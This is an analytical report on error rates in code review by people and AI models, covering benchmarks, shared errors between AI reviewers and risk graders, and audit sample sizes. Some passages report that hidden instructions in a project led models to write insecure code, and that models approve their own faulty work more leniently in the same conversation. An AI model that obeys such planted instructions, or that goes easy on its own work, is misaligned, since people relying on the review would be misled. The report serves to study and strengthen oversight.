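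*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction of such effects on solutions to programming contests. GPT-4o recognised 63.1% of the incorrect Python programs. That fell to 51.0% when the researchers added a comment declaring the code correct, and to 55.4% when they instead replaced the variable names with random letters, though neither edit changed what the programs did. When comments misdescribed the task, GPT-4o recognised 82.5% of the incorrect programs but accepted only 60.5% of the correct ones, down from 84.7%. Asking the models to write test cases before judging didn't remove these biases. These are older models, and current ones may well be harder to sway.

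The description attached to a change can also alter an AI reviewer's verdict, according to earlier research cited in Yang and colleagues' paper on SecPRBench.

One precaution is to review a change twice, with and without its comments, and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. Hiding the comments altogether would reduce accuracy only slightly, at least by the earlier CodeJudgeBench figures. Jiang and colleagues call the loss significant, but average accuracy fell only from 70.3% to 69.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without the comments.

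## Error rates in everyday review by people, by AI and by both

A company that lets an AI reviewer approve a change without a colleague's review may miss problems the colleague would have caught. At Vercel, colleagues may have been catching few problems, since they had approved over half of the company's pull requests without comment. Experiments suggest that human reviewers miss many security flaws, especially when nobody has asked them to look for any.

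### What people miss when nobody mentions security

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application that had seven known ones. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers did not necessarily do better, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

Those developers knew that they were doing a security review. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports on 146 developers who had no such warning. Each reviewed a change with a flaw in how the program checked its input, and 45% found the flaw. Another 14% found it once the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, and 41% never did.

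Some of the changes allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack, while others failed to reject invalid quantities, such as a negative number. Developers were seven times as likely to detect the SQL injection. Of those who never found the flaw in the change they reviewed, 91% had reviewed one with the unchecked quantity. If the two groups were equally large, about three quarters of the developers who reviewed that flaw missed it even after the warning.

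*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how instructions affect whether reviewers find vulnerabilities. Its 150 participants reviewed a change with two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption algorithm. Among participants without security instructions, 3% found one flaw and 21% found the other. Among those asked to focus on security, the figures were about 46% and 62%. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the checklist was tailored to the flaws in the change.

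So a single sentence of instruction made more difference than the choice between most of the AI models in SecPRBench. Most of those models were given a similar instruction, so it is fairer to compare them with people who were given one too, and few everyday reviewers are. A high-risk label might serve as such an instruction, and a low-risk label might have the opposite effect on anyone who still reads the change.

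### What got past reviewers at Chromium OS

People in these experiments reviewed strangers' code. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied real reviews in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers must have every change reviewed. They searched the comments on 404,878 reviews for 105 words such as "overflow" and "exploit", read the promising ones, and confirmed 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security defect. They then traced defects that developers fixed later back to 374 contributing changes that reviewers had approved.

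These counts can't show what share of defects reviewers missed, because the researchers collected the two groups separately and both are incomplete. Dividing 374 by the total of 890 gives 42%, but the share would fall to 27% if the word search found only half of the successful reviews, and it would rise if many missed defects are still undiscovered. Medical researchers use the same design, called a case-control study, to compare people who have a disease with people who don't. It can show what tends to go with an outcome, but not how common the outcome is.

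Some kinds of defect turned up almost entirely in one group:

| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Badly coordinated simultaneous operations | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty check on input | 9 | 72 |
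| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers mostly caught defects visible in a few lines of code, and missed those that require running the program or understanding more of it. AI reviewers in MalPR-Bench had much the same difficulty with missing checks and with evidence far from the changed lines. The last row of the table covers the kind of flaw found in curl's nine-line change.

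Paul and colleagues' method of collecting reviews may exaggerate these contrasts. A comment about a "race" (two operations that interfere with each other) contains one of their search words. But a reviewer who asks "who is allowed to call this?" would catch an access-control defect without using any of them. Automated testing is also good at finding cases where a program uses memory after releasing it, so developers probably discover more of these defects after reviewers miss them.

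Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories. The numbers of directories, files and changed lines were too closely correlated for the analysis to separate their effects. Human review therefore seems to have worked best on compact changes, which are also the ones companies most want to exempt from it. Exempting them probably gives up better-than-average review, but it may still be reasonable because compact changes also contain fewer defects.

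Reviewers had 4.55 times the odds of catching a defect if it was in a bug fix. They were also more likely to catch one when the review took longer, or when they had often reviewed the same file or exchanged reviews with the same author. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch one, and Paul and colleagues suggest this may be due to fatigue, haste or a lack of specific security skills. If fatigue or haste is the reason, the lighter workload at Vercel could have improved the remaining reviews. But busy reviewers may instead have done worse because they received harder changes.

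### AI comments on ordinary pull requests

Most pull requests contain no vulnerability, and an AI reviewer that comments on all of them can waste a lot of time. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 1,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. In 500 of them, people had raised at least one substantial problem that the author then fixed. The researchers chose the other 500, which had no known problem, to be similar in size to the first.

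A comment counts as correct in SWR-Bench if it identifies one of the problems that people raised. Every other comment counts as wrong. Another language model does the matching, and its decisions agreed closely with those of human experts. These are the results for three models running in the same review tool, PR-Review:

| Model | Known problems found | Known functional problems found | Comments that were correct |
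|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 65.0% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 40.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 19.7% | 37.5% | 14.9% |

Functional problems affect what the program does rather than how readable or well organised it is. The models found them much more often, perhaps because people disagree less about them. All three models date from 2025, and current ones probably find more. GPT-6 sol found over a third more of the flaws in SecPRBench than GPT-5.6 sol did, though an improvement on vulnerabilities may not carry over to everyday problems.

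The published figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro imply that it made about 670 comments on the pull requests with known problems and about 650 on those without, or roughly 1.3 per pull request in each half of the set. The number of comments was therefore almost useless as a sign that a change needed work, much as the number of findings was for GLM 5.3 on SecPRBench's repaired versions. About a third of the comments on the first half were correct, and none of those on the second half could be. In a project where fewer than half of the pull requests had problems, the overall share of correct comments would be lower than in this set.

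What a model finds also depends heavily on chance. Zeng and colleagues had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash review every change ten times and then merge its reports. The merged reports included 30.4% of the known problems, compared with 13.9% for a single review, and the share of comments that were correct stayed at about 17%.

### Comments that lead to the right repair

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an AI's review leads to fixes for problems that human reviewers raised. The benchmark, c-CRAB, contains 184 pull requests and 234 comments by human reviewers. For each comment, a model wrote an automated test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. An AI reviewer reviews the pull request, a separate coding agent revises the code to follow the review, and the automated test shows whether the problem is gone.

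| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| Any of the four | | 41.5% |

Some of the failures are debatable. In one pull request, a database field limited each entry to 200 characters. A human reviewer wanted a field type without that limit. Claude Code's comment flagged the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it, so the revised code failed the test. Counting this as a failure makes sense if the aim is the best repair, but a developer who read the comment would have learned of the problem.

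Most of the tests (82%) check the source code for a particular kind of edit, and only 42 run the program to check its behavior. Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 16 of those 42, so Claude Code's lead came entirely from the tests that check the source code. On those tests, Claude Code had more chances to suggest the expected edit because it made four times as many comments as Codex.

Zhang and colleagues also checked 92 of the AI comments by hand and judged 77 of them (84%) useful, meaning that they pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. Only about 15% of comments are correct by SWR-Bench's measure. The tools and models differ, but much of the gap must come from the definitions, because a valid comment that no human reviewer made is wrong under SWR-Bench's definition but useful under that of Zhang and colleagues.

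Neither figure establishes how many comments are really wrong. The 92 comments came from only six pull requests, and even a trivial suggestion can count as "useful". Zeng and colleagues examined 100 comments about functional problems that had been labeled wrong. They attributed 48 to a misunderstanding of the surrounding code and another 16 to vagueness, so many of the 100 do seem to have been labeled correctly. In one comment, the tool warned that an operation would fail if a variable had the wrong type, although the same change had just given it the right one.

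### Developers who start from an AI review

Many companies have people and AI review the same change, hoping that each will catch what the other misses. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this with 29 professional developers, who did 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted problems, from duplicated code to wrong logic. In a third of the reviews the developers worked alone, and in another third they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or extend.

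| | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had then searched as well as they did alone, and if their finds had been independent of GPT-4's, the two together would have found about

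*1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 71%*

Developers who started from an AI review found no more problems than developers working alone. Overlap may partly explain this, since people and GPT-4 probably both found the easiest problems. The developers with an AI review also concentrated on the lines it mentioned, which suggests that it drew their attention away from the rest of the program.

The additional problems they reported were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. One problem GPT-4 missed was a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The developers who reviewed the code were no less confident when they started from GPT-4's reviews.

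For the remaining third of the reviews, Tufano and colleagues wrote a review that listed every planted problem and presented it as the work of an AI. The developers kept nearly all of its findings. They still took 57 minutes on average, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. (The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that AI reviews slow people down, only that they don't save much time.)

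The experiment had 24 reviews in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, the participants read whole programs instead of diffs, and few of the planted problems involved security. A better AI reviewer would raise the share of problems found, because developers keep most of what it reports. But developers may well still tend to look where the AI has already looked, which matters most when the AI has missed a vulnerability and commented on something else, as CodeRabbit did with the saved runs.

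Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own. A company can do this only for changes that a person reviews, which excludes those exempted from human review on the AI's judgement.

### One change, opposite scores

These results don't combine into a ranking of people and AI. Suppose that a pull request adds a page without a permission check. A colleague overlooks this but asks the author to split up an overlong function, and the author does. An AI reviewer reports the missing check and says nothing about the function. Each test would score the two reviews differently:

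| If the pull request were part of | Colleague | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| c-CRAB | Found the problem | Missed it |
| SWR-Bench, with the flaw still undiscovered | Found the problem | Missed it and made a wrong comment |
| SecPRBench, after somebody discovers the flaw | Missed the flaw | Found it |

People score 100% in c-CRAB because it counts only problems that people raised. They would score zero in SecPRBench because developers had merged every flaw in it. Neither number measures how good people are at reviewing code. That selection of flaws is one reason the 78.1% that Grok 4.6 scored on SecPRBench can't be compared with the 45% of developers who found a flaw in an input check without a warning. Grok was also told to look for security failures, and it reviewed different flaws in much larger programs.

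The false-alarm figures have different denominators too. SWR-Bench reports the share of comments that are wrong, while Chen and colleagues report the share of harmless changes that PRGuard blocks. If a reviewer writes five unnecessary comments on one harmless change and none on nine others, its false-alarm rate is 100% by the first measure and, if a single comment can block a change, 10% by the second.

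In a fair comparison, people and AI would review the same random sample of changes with the same instructions and without seeing each other's comments. Security specialists would then check everything either reported. This would still leave out flaws that everyone missed, so the researchers would also need to plant some flaws or wait several years for others to be discovered.

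## Whether a model that misses a flaw can still grade the change as low-risk

Even the best model that Yang and colleagues tested missed more than a fifth of the vulnerabilities, yet companies use similar models to decide which changes can skip human review. One objection to this practice is that a model that misses a flaw has no grounds for calling the change safe. If its analysis of what the code does is wrong, its judgement that the code is harmless rests on the same error.

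The usual reply is that a model can grade a change by its subject without finding a flaw. Debian's two deleted lines were in `crypto/rand/md_rand.c`, and a grader could have sent them to a specialist without knowing how OpenSSL gathers randomness. A low-risk grade also doesn't require proof that the change is safe. A model that misses many vulnerabilities can still reasonably grade a new button colour as low-risk, because hardly any such changes contain a vulnerability.

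### When nothing in the diff signals security

The reply works only if the grader can tell that a change concerns security. In curl's nine-line change, the file was called `lib/smb.c` and the crucial line stored a pointer. To recognise the danger, a grader had to realise that curl might discard the connection while the request still needed it, which is the flaw itself. The pull request that let users resume a saved run also looked routine to anyone who didn't ask whose run it was. In cases like these, a model that misses the flaw is likely to miss that the change concerns security, because recognising either takes the same insight.

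Some models flag a change without identifying its flaw. In SecPRBench, Claude Opus 5.5 usually reported something even when it missed the flaw. But it also usually reported something on the repaired versions, so human reviewers who checked every change with a finding could have to read many harmless ones.

### Two flaws or eight

The damage depends on whether a model misses flaws in the same changes it wrongly grades as low-risk. Suppose a company receives 10,000 changes, of which 100 contain a vulnerability. An AI reviewer misses the flaw in 25 of those 100 changes, and a grader labels eight of the 100 low-risk. A change skips human review if the grader labels it low-risk and the reviewer finds nothing.

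If the two errors are independent, the number of flawed changes that pass both checks is

*100 × 0.25 × 0.08 = 2*

If they coincide as far as possible, all eight low-graded changes are among the 25 that the reviewer missed:

| The 100 flawed changes | Independent errors | Coinciding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw missed, graded low | 2 | 8 |
| Flaw missed, graded high | 23 | 17 |
| Flaw found, graded low | 6 | 0 |
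| Flaw found, graded high | 69 | 75 |

The reviewer catches six of the grader's eight mistakes if their errors are independent, but none if their errors coincide. In both columns, the reviewer's recall is 75% and the grader is correct on 92% of the flawed changes, so a company can't tell whether the errors coincide by measuring the two checks separately.

The errors can overlap even if the model never makes the same mistake twice, because some flaws are simply harder to recognise. Suppose that 80 of the 100 flaws are in code that obviously concerns security. The reviewer misses 12 of these and the grader labels one low. The other 20 are in innocent-looking code, where the reviewer misses 13 and the grader labels seven low. The totals are still 25 and eight. If the errors are independent *within* each group, the expected number that pass both checks is

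*80 × (12/80) × (1/80) + 20 × (13/20) × (7/20) ≈ 4.7*

That is more than twice the figure for full independence. Real systems probably have at least this kind of overlap because both checks usually read the same diff.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

The largest studies of shared errors use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may come from especially tempting options or mistakes in the answer key. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

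Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²) even if their errors are independent. The researchers therefore calculated how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

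*(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Their full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison was only between models from different developers.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. After accounting for accuracy, the judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model got 41%. An AI reviewer might similarly be too lenient towards code written by a model that shares its misconceptions.

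Fewer studies have looked at code, but their findings agree. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. A majority vote among several programs improved results less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent, and no group of models beat the best single one. *QuiLL* (2025), which is closer to code review, tested small, older models on known vulnerabilities. The models largely recognised the same ones, and none could explain certain others.

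*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests why different brand names are weak evidence that two models are independent. AI companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and test their products on the same benchmarks.

### Models that review their own code

The model that grades a change may also have written it. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code that an automatic solver had proved vulnerable, and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable, so models can often spot flaws in their own code. The test didn't measure false alarms, because all 89 pieces were vulnerable.

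Models judge their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write repairs for real software projects and then rate them. When the model rated repairs in a fresh conversation, one that passed the project's tests scored higher than one that failed them in 99% of pairs. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its repair in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in a single reply. The ratings rose mostly for the faulty repairs.

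In another of their experiments, hidden instructions in the project led the model to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when the code appeared as the model's own earlier work. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Companies can therefore avoid most of this leniency by starting a new conversation for the review, but this doesn't give the model any knowledge it lacked.

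A different model should help with that, but only if it is good enough. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems. One of the two models then reviewed each solution and could rewrite it, without running it:

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty solutions repaired | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
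| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Self-review helped GPT-5.5, which repaired nearly two thirds of its own faulty solutions. But GPT-5.5 did more harm than good when it reviewed Claude's work. However, contest problems test ordinary correctness, and a grader that only labels code can't break it.

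Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the overlap more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. In one round of reviews, Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, compared with 64 for two separate reviews by Claude. But GPT-5.4 found only 29 (31%) of the 94 errors that Claude missed, compared with 43% of all the errors, so it was less likely to catch the errors for which the company would need a second model.

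The mixed pair may also have done better than two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance. Song's figures are rough because a program matched findings to errors partly by keywords, and because the mixed pair in the main comparison did better than most of the other possible pairings.

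### Whether stated confidence gives a warning

A model that misses a flaw might still be less confident in its review. Meta relies on this to some extent, because its AI reviewer accepts a change only if it rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher (Adams et al.).

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested how well such ratings match the facts. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Three models, none of them current, wrote programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks and then estimated the chance that each program was secure. The researchers attacked the programs to test whether they were secure.

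GPT-4o-mini's confidence estimates averaged about 60%, but only 14% of its programs counted as secure. For 34% of all its programs, the model was at least 80% sure and the program was insecure. Even if the model had been that sure of every secure program, only about 29% of its high-confidence programs would have been secure. The models did worse at repairing vulnerabilities in real projects with many files, where between 70% and 83% of all repairs had a confidence of at least 80% but were insecure.

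These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Siddiq and colleagues counted a program as secure only if it also worked correctly, but they told the models to assume that it did. A broken program that nobody could attack therefore counted as overconfidence. The models were also judging their own code instead of reviewing somebody else's change, so the figures can't be applied directly to a threshold like Meta's.

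Two studies of ordinary questions suggest that a model's confidence is a real but weak signal of whether it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence tracks whether a model commits to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Still, in all 16 combinations of model and question set, the models declined to answer more often when their first answer had been wrong. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, and the models hardly changed how often they chose to answer. So telling a grader that missing a vulnerability carries a heavy penalty may not make it more careful. A company would do better to have ordinary code compare the model's confidence with a threshold set from measured error rates.

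A threshold helps when the model identifies an uncertainty, such as whether a permission check exists in a file it can't open. It helps much less when the model detects no sign of a problem, which is when it is most likely to both miss a flaw and grade the change as low-risk.

### Checks that fail on different changes

A company can reduce the overlap by adding a check that fails for different reasons. A second model does this only partly, since all eight models missed 23 of the flaws in SecPRBench. Adding Opus 5.5 to the three models with the highest recall caught only three more flaws.

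Fixed path rules don't depend on how a model reads the code. If every change under `auth/` needs a human reader, a dangerous edit there gets one even if the model carelessly mistakes it for a refactor or is manipulated into calling it one. But path rules do little about flaws in files whose names don't suggest security, such as curl's pointer, and the model is also most likely to fail on those files. A company can add a file to the rules after somebody discovers a flaw in it, but by then that flaw has already got through.

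Tests are more promising because they run the program. Suppose the online shop has a standing test that logs in as one customer and requests another customer's orders. It will detect a missing permission check on that page, however harmless the diff looks. For most of the flaws in SecPRBench, Yang and colleagues had an input that triggered the flaw, so a test with that input could have caught it before the merge, but nobody had thought of the input at the time. Tests that come with the change are less independent, because a person or AI agent that writes both the code and the tests will probably not test a case it overlooked.

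A company can also have people audit a random sample of the changes graded low-risk, so that a flawed change is as likely to be read as a harmless one, no matter how safe it looks. The company should tell the auditors to look for vulnerabilities, since participants in Braz and colleagues' experiment found far more when told to focus on security. However, auditing 1% of changes will stop only about 1% of the flaws, so the main use of an audit is to measure how many get through.

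### How many changes to audit

Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its low-graded changes contain a vulnerability. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of finding no flaws in a random sample of *n* changes would be 0.999ⁿ. The company needs a sample large enough to bring this down to 5%:

*n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995*

So the auditors must read 2,995 changes and find nothing. If the company wants to allow for a flaw or two, it needs a larger sample:

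| Flaws allowed in the sample | Changes to read |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |

The company has to choose a row in advance, because if it reads 2,995 changes, finds a flaw and keeps reading until the numbers look better, it gives itself extra chances to pass by luck.

These sample sizes also assume that the auditors catch every flaw. If they catch only half, a true rate of one in 1,000 looks like one in 2,000, and the company has to audit 5,990 changes without finding a flaw. A larger sample doesn't help with flaws that no auditor would recognise.

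The audit could distinguish the two columns of the earlier table, but not reliably. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 changes skip human review. Two flaws among them is a rate of one in 3,000, and eight is a rate of one in 750. If the auditors catch every flaw, a system at the worse rate would pass the 2,995-change audit only about 2% of the time. A system at the better rate would still pass only about 37% of the time, because a sample of that size contains one flaw on average. A company could therefore fail the audit even though its system comfortably meets the target.

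At Meta, 2,995 changes would be less than 1% of those RADAR had landed. Vercel, which merges roughly 230 pull requests a week without human review, would have to read every one of them for about three months. At the hypothetical $30 per reading used earlier, the audit would cost about $90,000. Such a strict bound is probably impractical for most small companies.

An easier way to measure the overlap would be for a company to give its grader old changes that are known to have introduced vulnerabilities, then compare the grades with the flaws that its AI reviewer missed. SecPRBench's 265 changes would be enough for a first attempt. If Opus 5.5 graded 8% of them low, that would be about 21 changes. Five or six of these would be among the 69 whose flaws it missed if the two kinds of error were independent, and all 21 would be if they overlapped completely. A web company would do better to use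 its own old flaws if it has enough of them, because almost any change to a browser or an encryption library is sensitive because of its subject. The experiment would show whether the search for flaws catches any of the grader's mistakes, but not how common vulnerabilities are among everyday changes.
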